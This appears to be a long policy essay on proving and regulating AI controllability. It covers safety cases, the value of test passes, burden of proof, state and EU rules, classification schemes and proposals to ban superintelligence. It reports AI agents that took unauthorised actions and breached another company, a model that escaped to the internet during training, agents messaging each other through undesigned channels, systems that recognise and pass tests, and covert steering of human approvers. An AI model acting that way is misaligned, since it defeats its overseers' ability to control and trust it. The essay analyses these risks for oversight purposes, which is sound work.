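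Aviation and nuclear power use much stricter figures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* limits a failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft to about one per billion hours of flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide 1.174* uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. If an AI safety case covers one year, a 0.1 percent limit is ten times as high as the nuclear benchmark, even though core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant.

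No manufacturer could demonstrate the aviation figure by flying, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without such a failure, more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. If two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers must then look for anything that could stop both pumps together, such as contaminated fluid.

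Aviation regulators don't assign software a failure rate, because programming errors don't appear at a known rate the way parts wear out. Instead, they require stricter methods of writing and checking a program when its failure would be more dangerous. These methods trace each piece of code back to a written requirement, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

AI developers also have little that could replace the pump data. New models replace old ones within months, and an old model's record may not apply to its successor. The worst failures have not happened, so nobody can count them, and developers have not always known about the lesser failures that have. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced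 security, no internet access*. If OpenAI had calculated a failure rate before that review, the rate would have been too low.

### What a pass is worth

Without such data, developers rely heavily on tests, and the people judging the case need to know how far a pass should change their minds. Suppose that 10 percent of systems of some kind are uncontrollable. Of these, 80 percent pass a certain test anyway, perhaps because they recognise it, and 99 percent of the controllable systems pass too. For 1,000 systems, the results would be:

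| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Controllable | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Total | 971 | 29 | 1,000 |

Of the 971 systems that pass, 80 are uncontrollable, so a pass lowers the probability that a system is uncontrollable only from 10 percent to about 8.2 percent. A failure is much more informative. Of the 29 systems that fail, 20 are uncontrollable, so a failure raises the probability to 69 percent.

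A developer might advertise that the test correctly passes 99 percent of controllable systems, but the value of a pass depends mostly on how many uncontrollable systems also pass. To reduce the probability that a system that passes is uncontrollable to 1 percent, the test would have to pass only about 9 percent of uncontrollable systems instead of 80 percent.

More tests help if they have different weaknesses. If the results were independent, passing 23 tests of this quality would bring the probability below 0.1 percent. But if the same 80 systems recognise every test, the probability will stay near 8 percent no matter how many tests the developer runs.

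Nobody knows the true figures for advanced AI. The 10 percent is a judgement, and researchers can measure the 80 percent mostly on systems they have built to be uncontrollable. With the same test, someone who started at 50 percent would end at about 45 percent, and someone who started at 1 percent would end at about 0.8 percent. A weak test leaves them almost as far apart as before, so the decision will depend largely on which of them has to prove their case.

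### Who carries the burden of proof

Others share Yampolskiy's view that those who claim control must prove it. In September 2026 the journalist Ezra Klein argued that AI companies should have to show that AI that can improve itself is safe before they pursue it, Zinner reports. Some companies accept part of this burden. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 committed it to developing an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of company policies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that developers should have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place".

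Others hold that a government should need evidence of danger before it restricts a system. Nobody can prove that a general system will never do harm, so a regulator who demanded such proof could block any system, including ones that would help to find medicines or repair security flaws. This is a strong objection to requiring certainty, but a much weaker one to requiring evidence that the risk is below a stated level. Another objection is that small companies would struggle to afford a long safety case. Lehane's answer is to apply the rules only to the few large companies that develop the most capable systems.

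Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, falls between these views: he asks for a great deal of evidence but would leave the company to judge it. He told Klein that containment failures are engineering problems, and that shutting the AI companies down would be right only if they concluded that they couldn't contain their experiments. He also said that a company that believes its systems are out of control should not ship products, and he wants AI companies to spend far more on checking. He said that 80 percent of Nvidia works on verification.

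It seems reasonable to make the developer argue first, because it has the weights, logs and test results and profits from deployment, while other people would suffer much of the harm if control failed. But the developer also has an incentive to choose evidence that suits it, so Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They compare this to putting the AI on trial. They also want auditors to keep checking the safety case after deployment and to withdraw approval if new evidence refutes it.

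The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear and time is short. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, sets a rule for alerts about likely breaches of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, someone has to justify continuing. But in the September incident, staff were confused about whether the run should have stopped, and it continued for two and a half hours, five times as long as the rule would have allowed for a critical alert.

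Engineers can build the same rule into equipment. 日本時事新聞 reported that if OpenAI's central halt system becomes unavailable, frontier models on research jobs stop producing output. The work therefore can't continue when the means of stopping it has broken.

### What current rules require

American states mostly require developers to describe their precautions and report failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

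Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor might find that a developer's claims of control are weak, but an annual audit can come months after a model is deployed.

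The federal government relies on voluntary agreements. On 9 September 2026, a group of advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Until he did, the public could not tell what the government expected a developer to show. Later that month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

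A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October 2026, would place the burden of proof on the government. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This standard would be hard to meet because the developer would hold most of the evidence, and a system that might escape control in a year is not an imminent danger. In the example of the 1,000 systems, a system that failed the test would still have a 31 percent chance of being controllable, and officials would also have to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

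As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States requires the developer of a frontier model to show before deployment that people can control it. The European Union comes closer. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also agree to tell regulators, before putting a model on the market, why they consider its risks acceptable, including the risk of losing control. They don't have to wait for the regulators to agree before releasing the model.

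### Why release can be too late

These rules mainly cover models that a company offers to the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the California and EU rules, covers models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

Most of the activity in the July breach came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, 日本時事新聞 reported, so a demonstration due at release would never have taken place. OpenAI explained that the breach happened during a test of hacking ability, for which it had deliberately reduced the model's safeguards. Another company suffered the damage while OpenAI was gathering evidence for a later decision about safety. In September, a demonstration at release would also have come too late, because the model that reached the internet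 was still in training.

OpenAI now requires evidence earlier, at the safety reviews between stages described in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Before a model leaves isolation for internal deployment, staff test whether it tries to get around security restrictions and whether they can monitor it well. They also replay records of real programming work to see how it would behave. Once employees start using it, OpenAI monitors all of the model's activity, then reviews the alerts from that period again before release. Outsiders also test the most capable models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions at each stage.

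Even training may need its own case. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Before restarting, it added two independent layers of blocking to the route the model had used to escape. It also chose to start a new run rather than continue training the model involved. The scoring rule had already penalised that behaviour correctly, so OpenAI could not attribute the escape to a scoring error.

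The pause let OpenAI repair a known fault but did not show that there were no others. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other groups would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This gives outsiders a chance to challenge a safety case before release, although OpenAI's management still decides whether to go ahead.

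## Sorting AI systems by how controllable they are

A law that allows some AI systems and forbids others needs a way to tell them apart. Yampolskiy called for a clear boundary between controllable and non-controllable systems but did not say where it should lie. Other writers have drawn boundaries based on what a system can do, how it works, or how much people delegate to it.

An inspector has to be able to tell which class a system belongs to before it is deployed. She can find out whether a computer has a network connection, but not whether a model would escape if it could. The classes also have to separate more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones. The weights in a model are easy to count, but a small model that runs the valves in a chemical plant can do more harm than a huge one that summarises novels. And a system has to stay in its class when somebody connects it to other software.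 A model that only writes text can't delete a database by itself, but it can once someone adds a few lines of code that run its text as commands.

### Why two classes are not enough

Engineers can prove that some systems are controllable and that others are not. The rank test, for example, can show that an operator has no way to steer some part of a system. For most advanced AI systems, though, nobody has shown either. For instance, nobody has shown whether customers can reliably redirect a coding agent halfway through a long job.

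AI systems fall into at least three classes: those shown to be controllable, those shown to be uncontrollable, and those whose status is undetermined. Yampolskiy writes that a problem may be solvable, unsolvable, undecidable or partially solvable, and that nobody knows with any confidence which applies to AI control. Despite Rice's theorem, people can settle particular undetermined cases.

A law with only two classes has to put undetermined systems in one of them. Suppose regulators examine 100 systems and find that 20 are controllable, 5 are uncontrollable and 75 are undetermined. A law that forbids only systems shown to be uncontrollable would allow 95 of them, while a law that allows only systems shown to be controllable would allow 20. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the difference of 75 systems comes entirely from the burden of proof.

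Since controllability depends on the controller and the setting, one set of weights can belong to two classes at once. The software repair agent might be classed as controllable on its developer's isolated computers but as undetermined when a customer runs it with internet access.

### Narrow and general systems

Yampolskiy sorts systems by the range of work they can do and by whether they improve themselves. His classes are narrow AI, general AI, superintelligence, and superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He divides narrow AI into static systems and systems that can learn. He expects narrow systems to be easier to control because they have a finite number of possible decisions, so designers could in principle guard against every bad one. A superintelligence would have infinitely many possible decisions and therefore infinitely many ways to fail.

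But a finite number of cases can still be far too large to check. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Nobody could test a program that predicts protein structures on all of them. A proof, however, can cover even an infinite number of cases. For example, researchers have proved that a short program adds every pair of whole numbers correctly. The protein predictor is easy to control because it can only output a list of atom positions.

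How narrow an AI system is gives only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. In the University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe*, Yampolskiy compares earlier AI to a hammer, which doesn't decide whether its user builds a house or kills someone. A self-driving car is also narrow, but it makes decisions constantly and can kill people.

### Three properties and five tiers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Chapter 8*, of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, separates the AI development that governments must prevent from the development they must manage. He wants crisp definitions for anything they forbid, and accepts that there will be many grey areas in what they manage. He thinks that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine three properties:

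- **Autonomy:** the system can do many-step tasks or take complex actions in the world without much human oversight, or someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it has a wide range of uses, including tasks that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks.

A system is easier to manage if it lacks high capability, generality or autonomy. A general and autonomous assistant that isn't very capable can do only limited damage. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and a highly capable general system without autonomy needs a person to act on its answers. The tiers are based on how many of these three properties a system has.

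| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, with requirements for controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
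| 4 | Above a cap on computing power | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The tiers set how much a developer has to show about a system's controllability, rather than classifying the system as controllable or uncontrollable. This is appropriate because most of the important cases are undetermined.

However, counting treats the properties as interchangeable, even though they affect control differently. The protein predictor is strong only in intelligence and a mediocre share-trading bot is strong only in autonomy, so both are in tier 1, but only the bot can lose its owner's money by acting unsupervised. Aguirre also accepts that some narrow systems deserve more scrutiny than they would get from the count alone. His example is an AI expert in virology that takes no actions itself. It might obey its user perfectly and still be very dangerous, because the user might want to make a virus.

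### Agents and systems that only answer

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish systems that pursue goals from systems that only explain and predict. They argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to preserve itself and gain power, since both help it achieve the goal. They propose building a "Scientist AI" with no goals about the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

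Even a system that only predicts can influence events. Suppose voters follow an election forecast so closely that publishing a 90 percent chance for a candidate gives her a 90 percent chance, and publishing 10 percent gives her 10 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a system that learned only to be accurate could influence who wins without becoming less accurate. Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect on anything, a question with only one right answer. They would also keep the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. They expect more computing power to make the system safer by bringing it closer to the correct probabilities, whereas more computing power seems to make current systems more prone to deception.

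This is a plan for research, and a developer who followed it would still have to show that no agent had formed inside the network. An inspector can more easily check what surrounds the model. *ASTELD*, a classification of agents from August 2026, defines an autonomous AI agent as one that keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes plans with several steps, uses outside tools, and can act without approval for each step. Chatbots don't meet this definition because they have no tools or lasting memory. An inspector can look for all four features, but a developer can add them in an afternoon.

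The line is not sharp. Bengio and colleagues describe making an agent less dangerous, without removing its agency, by giving it knowledge of only one field, limiting its actions, or letting it plan only a short way ahead. The long-term planning agents that Cohen wants governments to ban are at the far end of the same scale.

### Many services in place of one system

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler questions whether advanced AI needs to be a single system. He describes a growing collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as developing new services. Together they could do everything a general AI could. Drexler thinks people imagine a single artificial mind because they model AI on a rational agent, which puts intelligence in an "implicitly anthropomorphic frame".

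Under his scheme, an inspector would ask how a system divides its work. If separate services design a drug, check it for side effects and order the ingredients, people can examine what passes between them and replace one service without changing the others. Aguirre likes this kind of arrangement for the same reason. Even if nobody understands how a particular component works inside, no component comes close to having all three of his dangerous properties.

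It is hard to show that the services are separate. Developers today often use one general model for all of them, with different instructions for each, so a fault in the model can affect both the designer and the checker. Services may also communicate through channels that aren't in the system's design. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 by leaving each other messages on a shared server.

### Levels of autonomy

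Engineers have graded machines by independence for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment from a distance. The car industry later adopted levels of driving automation. One of the newest scales for AI agents, in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), dates from November 2026 and has five levels:

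- **A0:** the agent only observes.
- **A1:** it analyses, recommends or proposes actions, but can't itself cause any effect that matters.
- **A2:** it takes an action that matters only after a person approves it, or after an equivalent outside check.
- **A3:** it takes such actions by itself within set limits.
- **A4:** it can also pass limited authority to other agents.

The paper separates these levels from permission for particular actions. For example, two agents may both have permission to issue refunds while only one needs approval for each refund. The paper presents the levels as part of its own system and does not claim they suit every purpose.

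*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and, at the last level, observer, who can only watch. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) builds on a similar idea and proposes grading an agent's capability first, then deciding how much autonomy to allow it. The grade informs that decision but doesn't determine it, so an organisation can keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

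Separating autonomy from capability is useful because people often confuse them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of published criteria, most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. A single autonomy level can also hide large differences between tasks. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), nine people who helped build an AI model rated how independently AI had worked on 11 kinds of task, using a scale from 1 to 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was at level 2, and nobody rated it above 3.

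All these scales measure how much people leave to an agent, but judging control also requires knowing whether people could take it back. An A3 agent is under control only if its limits hold, while control of an A2 agent depends on the person who approves its actions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people whose AI agent had covert instructions to favour one option chose that option 86 percent of the time, though some might have chosen it anyway. If an approver nearly always follows the agent's advice, an agent classified as A2 is close to A3 in practice.

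### Fixed and self-modifying systems

The remaining scheme classifies systems by whether they can change themselves. Test results from March still apply in June if the system is unchanged, but they may no longer apply if it has changed itself. No general procedure can determine whether they still apply for every kind of change.

An inspector can compare two copies of a system's weights to check whether they have changed, but that isn't enough for an agent that keeps notes. If the agent writes "skip the slow safety check" in a file that it reads every morning, its behaviour will change although its weights don't. A system is fixed only if its weights, memory, instructions and tools are all fixed, and few useful agents meet that standard.

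Recursive self-improvement is at the other extreme. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company wrote, "We are not there yet". Anthropic measures how close AI is to this with a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.

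Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research report that Anthropic's Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, but Anthropic found none that Claude did fully autonomously.

An average like 26 percent can hide the most important case, where AI runs an entire project. If there are ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks, it might lead two or three in every line, with people doing or closely directing most of each project. Or it might lead all ten tasks in two lines and six elsewhere, which means it is already running two whole projects with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which AI leads every task.

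### Five systems under every scheme

The table classifies five kinds of system by each scheme's definitions, assuming that the three general ones use the best models of December 2026. Some placements are debatable. Any of the five would move to Aguirre's tier 4 if it exceeded his cap on computing power.

| | Tic-tac-toe program | Protein-structure predictor | Chat assistant | Coding agent that works for days | System that trains its successor |
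|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow or general** | Narrow | Narrow | General | General | General and self-improving |
| **Aguirre's tier** | 0, or 1 if read literally | 1 | 2, or 3 if someone could easily make it autonomous | 3 | 3 |
| **Agent or not** | Barely | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Services or one system** | One service | One service | One general system | Either, depending on its design | Either, depending on who directs the stages |
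| **Autonomy level** | A1 | A1 | A1, or higher with tools | A3, or A4 if it starts other agents | A2 to A4, depending on who approves each step |
| **Fixed or self-modifying** | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed between updates, unless it has a memory | Fixed weights, but changing notes and files | Self-modifying |
| **What people have shown** | Controllable | Controllable, in the sense that it can only return structures | Undetermined | Undetermined, though people can prove some limits | Undetermined |

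Aguirre's definition is reasonable, but read literally it counts a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly as strong in intelligence, because no expert can beat it. The program therefore belongs in tier 1. This does no harm, because the requirements in tier 1 depend on the risk, but a ban with a similar flaw could prohibit a harmless program.

The schemes differ most on the chat assistant. It is grouped with the coding agent when systems are sorted by generality, and with the protein predictor when they are sorted by whether they act without approval. This matters because the chat assistant and the coding agent may be the same model with different software around it. A law about general systems would cover both, while a law about agents would cover only the coding agent until somebody gave the chat assistant tools.

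Autonomy and self-modification also give different rankings for the system that trains its successor. If a person has to approve every training run, the system is only at A2 on the autonomy scale, below an ordinary coding agent. But that person may be relying on tests that the system designed for a successor nobody has used before, so self-modification seems the better guide to how controllable the system is.

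Nobody has shown that any of the five systems is uncontrollable. Yampolskiy would say this has been shown for a self-improving superintelligence, but his proofs don't establish it, and a system that trains its successor need not be a superintelligence. So a law that banned only systems shown to be uncontrollable would ban nothing in the table, and a law that allowed only systems shown to be controllable would allow only the tic-tac-toe program and the protein predictor.

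### Labels that stop being true

The most common objection to any line between tools and agents is that tools are easy to turn into agents. A short program can list some possible actions, use a predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carry out the best one, check the result and repeat. The combination is an agent, even though the predictor hasn't changed. Someone could do this with a Scientist AI.

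Early attempts to turn chat models into agents often failed because the models made too many mistakes. If each step succeeds 97 percent of the time, a 20-step task succeeds only 54 percent of the time, and a 100-step task about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, an agent can get through nearly 700 steps before its chance of success falls to half. A developer who makes a chat assistant more reliable only to improve its answers will therefore also make it a much better agent.

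One reply is to classify the whole combination and hold whoever assembles it responsible. Another is to classify a model by what someone could easily turn it into. Aguirre would count a system as passive only if it stayed passive after modest changes. By that standard, hardly any of the best chat models are passive. That is probably correct, but it leaves few general tools permitted. He suggests training some models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do, though such models would be much less useful to people who want help with plans.

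Neither reply works well once the weights are public. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that nobody can solve the "global" control problem, meaning control of every advanced AI in the world. However safe a program is, someone with a copy can remove the safety features and distribute the result. A label for a public model therefore has to cover altered copies too, unless the law can keep people from making them. The argument doesn't show that the original is uncontrollable.

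Commercial pressure also moves systems up the autonomy scale. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for people. A ten-hour session would therefore include eight hours of waiting and two of work. Doubling the model's speed would shorten the session only to nine hours, while removing the people would shorten it to two. As developers speed up the rest of the work, waiting for people takes up a larger share of the total time.

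Feng and colleagues are right that developers choose this, and they suggest that certificates could govern how much autonomy an agent has. But a certificate records only what people are supposed to do. Pistillo and colleagues suggest checking whether they still do it by mixing deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents in with the real ones and counting how many the human approvers reject. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of imaginary weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. If an approver lets most of the flawed proposals through, the regulator could move the agent from A2 to A3 regardless of its certificate.

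Narrow systems can also combine into a system that none of their labels covers. Suppose one program can read a company's customer records but can't send anything, and another can send emails but can't read the records. An engineer could prove that neither will ever reveal a customer's address. Once somebody connects them, the pair can email the whole customer list to a stranger. Both proofs are still correct, but they cover only each program on its own. The engineer can restore the guarantee by, for example, putting a filter between the two that lets through only order numbers, and proving that the filter works. But with 50 programs there are 1,225 possible pairs, and some dangers may need three or more programs together, so it is more practical to allow only a short list of connections.

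Finally, a system may become more capable in the year after it is tested, even if its weights don't change, as users write better instructions, connect new tools and let the model work longer on each problem. A regulator who sorts systems by capability can allow for this with a margin, for instance by treating a model that can do one-day tasks as if it could do ten-day ones, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

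Sorting by access avoids some of this guesswork, because better instructions don't give an agent a password. A more capable agent may still obtain one, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. The label is therefore only as reliable as the barrier that limits access, and a proof about that barrier will stay useful for longer than a test in which the agent failed to get past it.

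## Pausing or banning systems that cannot be shown controllable

Nobody has shown that people can control the most advanced AI agents, let alone the superintelligence that several companies are trying to build. Some people conclude that governments should forbid such systems, at least for now. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can yet show that people would be able to control a superintelligence.
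2. If people lost control of one, they might never be able to undo the damage.
3. A society that waits can still build one later.
4. Nobody should therefore build one until somebody has shown that people can control it.

The argument for waiting depends on how much research would achieve in the meantime. A delay may be well worth its downsides if ten more years of research would make control much more likely. But if research stalls because nobody has built the systems researchers need to study, the delay has the same downsides and achieves little.

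The case for banning AI systems whose controllability is undetermined is strong only where a failure would be irreversible, so it supports a partial ban. It would not justify banning a software repair agent, for example, if the developer could restore the affected files from a backup after the agent ignored an order.

### What the main proposals would forbid

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't agree quickly, according to an extract quoted in a draft bill from Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026). More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists, including Elon Musk, backed the letter, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center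 Moratorium Act*, a press release from the same office. No leading developer stopped. Musk launched his own AI company in July 2023, and several companies have since trained models far more powerful than GPT-4.

Unlike the letter, which specified a period of time, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. HumanXAI (2026) describes an American declaration that sets a similar condition and would also ban designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban on long-term planning agents also depends on a system's design.

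Aguirre would base the limits on computing power, because auditors can count it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives his limits as 10²⁷ operations in total or 10²⁰ operations per second. A computer running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁷ in about four months.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would set a much lower limit. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By outside estimates, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, so the treaty would ban a training run the size of GPT-4's. It would also restrict AI algorithm research that brings superintelligence closer. According to the paper, the treaty might have to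 last for decades.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in *Persuasion* in June, makes a similar case. Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition that would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence to deter everyone else.

The most detailed American legislative proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and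 jail violators*). Once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules, companies would need its approval before deploying an advanced system.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), gave it "long odds" in a Republican-majority Congress. If the bill hasn't passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

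| Proposal | What it forbids | Where the line is | What would lift it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training, for at least six months | More powerful than GPT-4 | The end of the pause | Developers, or governments if developers don't act |
| 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| Aguirre | Training or running very large systems | 10²⁷ operations, or 10²⁰ a second | A decision to raise the cap | Governments, by agreement |
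| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and some research | 10²⁴ operations | Changes to the limits once safeguards exist | Member countries, with a technical body |
| Miotti's treaty | Developing superintelligence | Superintelligence | No condition | Member countries |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Either of two definitions | Repeal of the law | Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on advanced AI | 10²⁵ operations | A fully staffed department with clear rules | The new department |

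### When a ban would end

Yampolskiy wants proof of control before anyone develops AI, and he also argues that control of a superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, a moratorium that lasts until someone supplies the proof is a permanent ban. A law that demands certainty is also a permanent ban, since no engineering provides certainty. Legislators who want a temporary ban therefore have to specify the level of risk they would accept and the kinds of evidence that would count. The impossibility theorems don't rule out a particular system meeting such a standard.

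Biologists once ended a moratorium without proof that the research was safe. In 1974, a group of them asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with graded containment. Riskier experiments needed stronger barriers, and a few remained off limits. This worked partly because the biologists could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody knows how to build a similar weakness into a capable AI agent without making it much less useful.

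The Statement would end the ban only once there is scientific consensus, and whether there is consensus may depend on which scientists are polled. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 AI researchers work for AI companies, and 90 percent of them think that people could control a proposed superintelligence, while only 40 percent of the other 400 agree. Overall, 70 percent then think it could be controlled. If ending the ban requires two-thirds support, it would end after a poll of all 1,000 researchers but not after a poll of only the 400 outside the companies.

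No choice of experts is neutral. Company researchers know the systems best, but they may profit from deployment, and colleagues who thought the work too dangerous may already have left. The Statement does not name a body to decide. Governments could set up something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews published research and states how confident it is in each finding. But unlike climate scientists, who can measure the climate, a panel on superintelligence would have to reach its verdict before a superintelligence existed to study.

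Such a panel shouldn't be satisfied with good behaviour in tests, since a capable agent may recognise that it is being tested. It might be persuaded by a barrier designed to work regardless of the system's aims, if independent teams had tried for years to break it and failed. It would also need some evidence about those aims, perhaps from a method of interpreting neural networks that had exposed problems nobody had deliberately planted. All this evidence would come from weaker systems, and the panel would still have to judge whether it applied to a stronger one.

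MIRI's treaty has an advantage here because its limits can be adjusted. If members thought they understood systems trained with 10²⁴ operations, they could allow 10²⁵, predict how the new systems would behave, and lower the limit again if their predictions were wrong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews another draft treaty, whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. Frequent reviews let members respond to evidence, but they also give companies a yearly chance to lobby for a higher limit.

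The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill ends when the department has its full staff and has set clear rules, so nobody has to show that AI systems are controllable unless those rules require it. Roll Call reported that Donald Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But a hostile president who tried to weaken the law by leaving the department understaffed would keep the pause in force.

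A bill Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) has a similar weakness. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Congress could end the moratorium with a weak law, as long as the law appeared to provide that protection.

No evidence would end the permanent ban automatically, but Congress could repeal it, as it can any statute. Someone who had found a way to control a superintelligence could take the evidence to Congress and ask for a change. The developer would bear the burden of proof, and whoever is in office at the time would decide how much proof is enough.

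The Statement's other requirement, public support, is also hard to measure. HumanXAI quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that polling showed 95 percent of Americans oppose an unregulated race to superintelligence. But someone who opposes an unregulated race could still accept a regulated one. A vote on a particular system, after the public has seen the evidence, would be a better test, though it would leave out people in other countries, who would share the risk.

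### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Opponents of a ban object that nobody can say exactly what it forbids. Gizmodo calls superintelligence a "nebulous term", and descriptions of the Sanders–Casar bill differ on which systems it covers. In the 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Stan describes the later text as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

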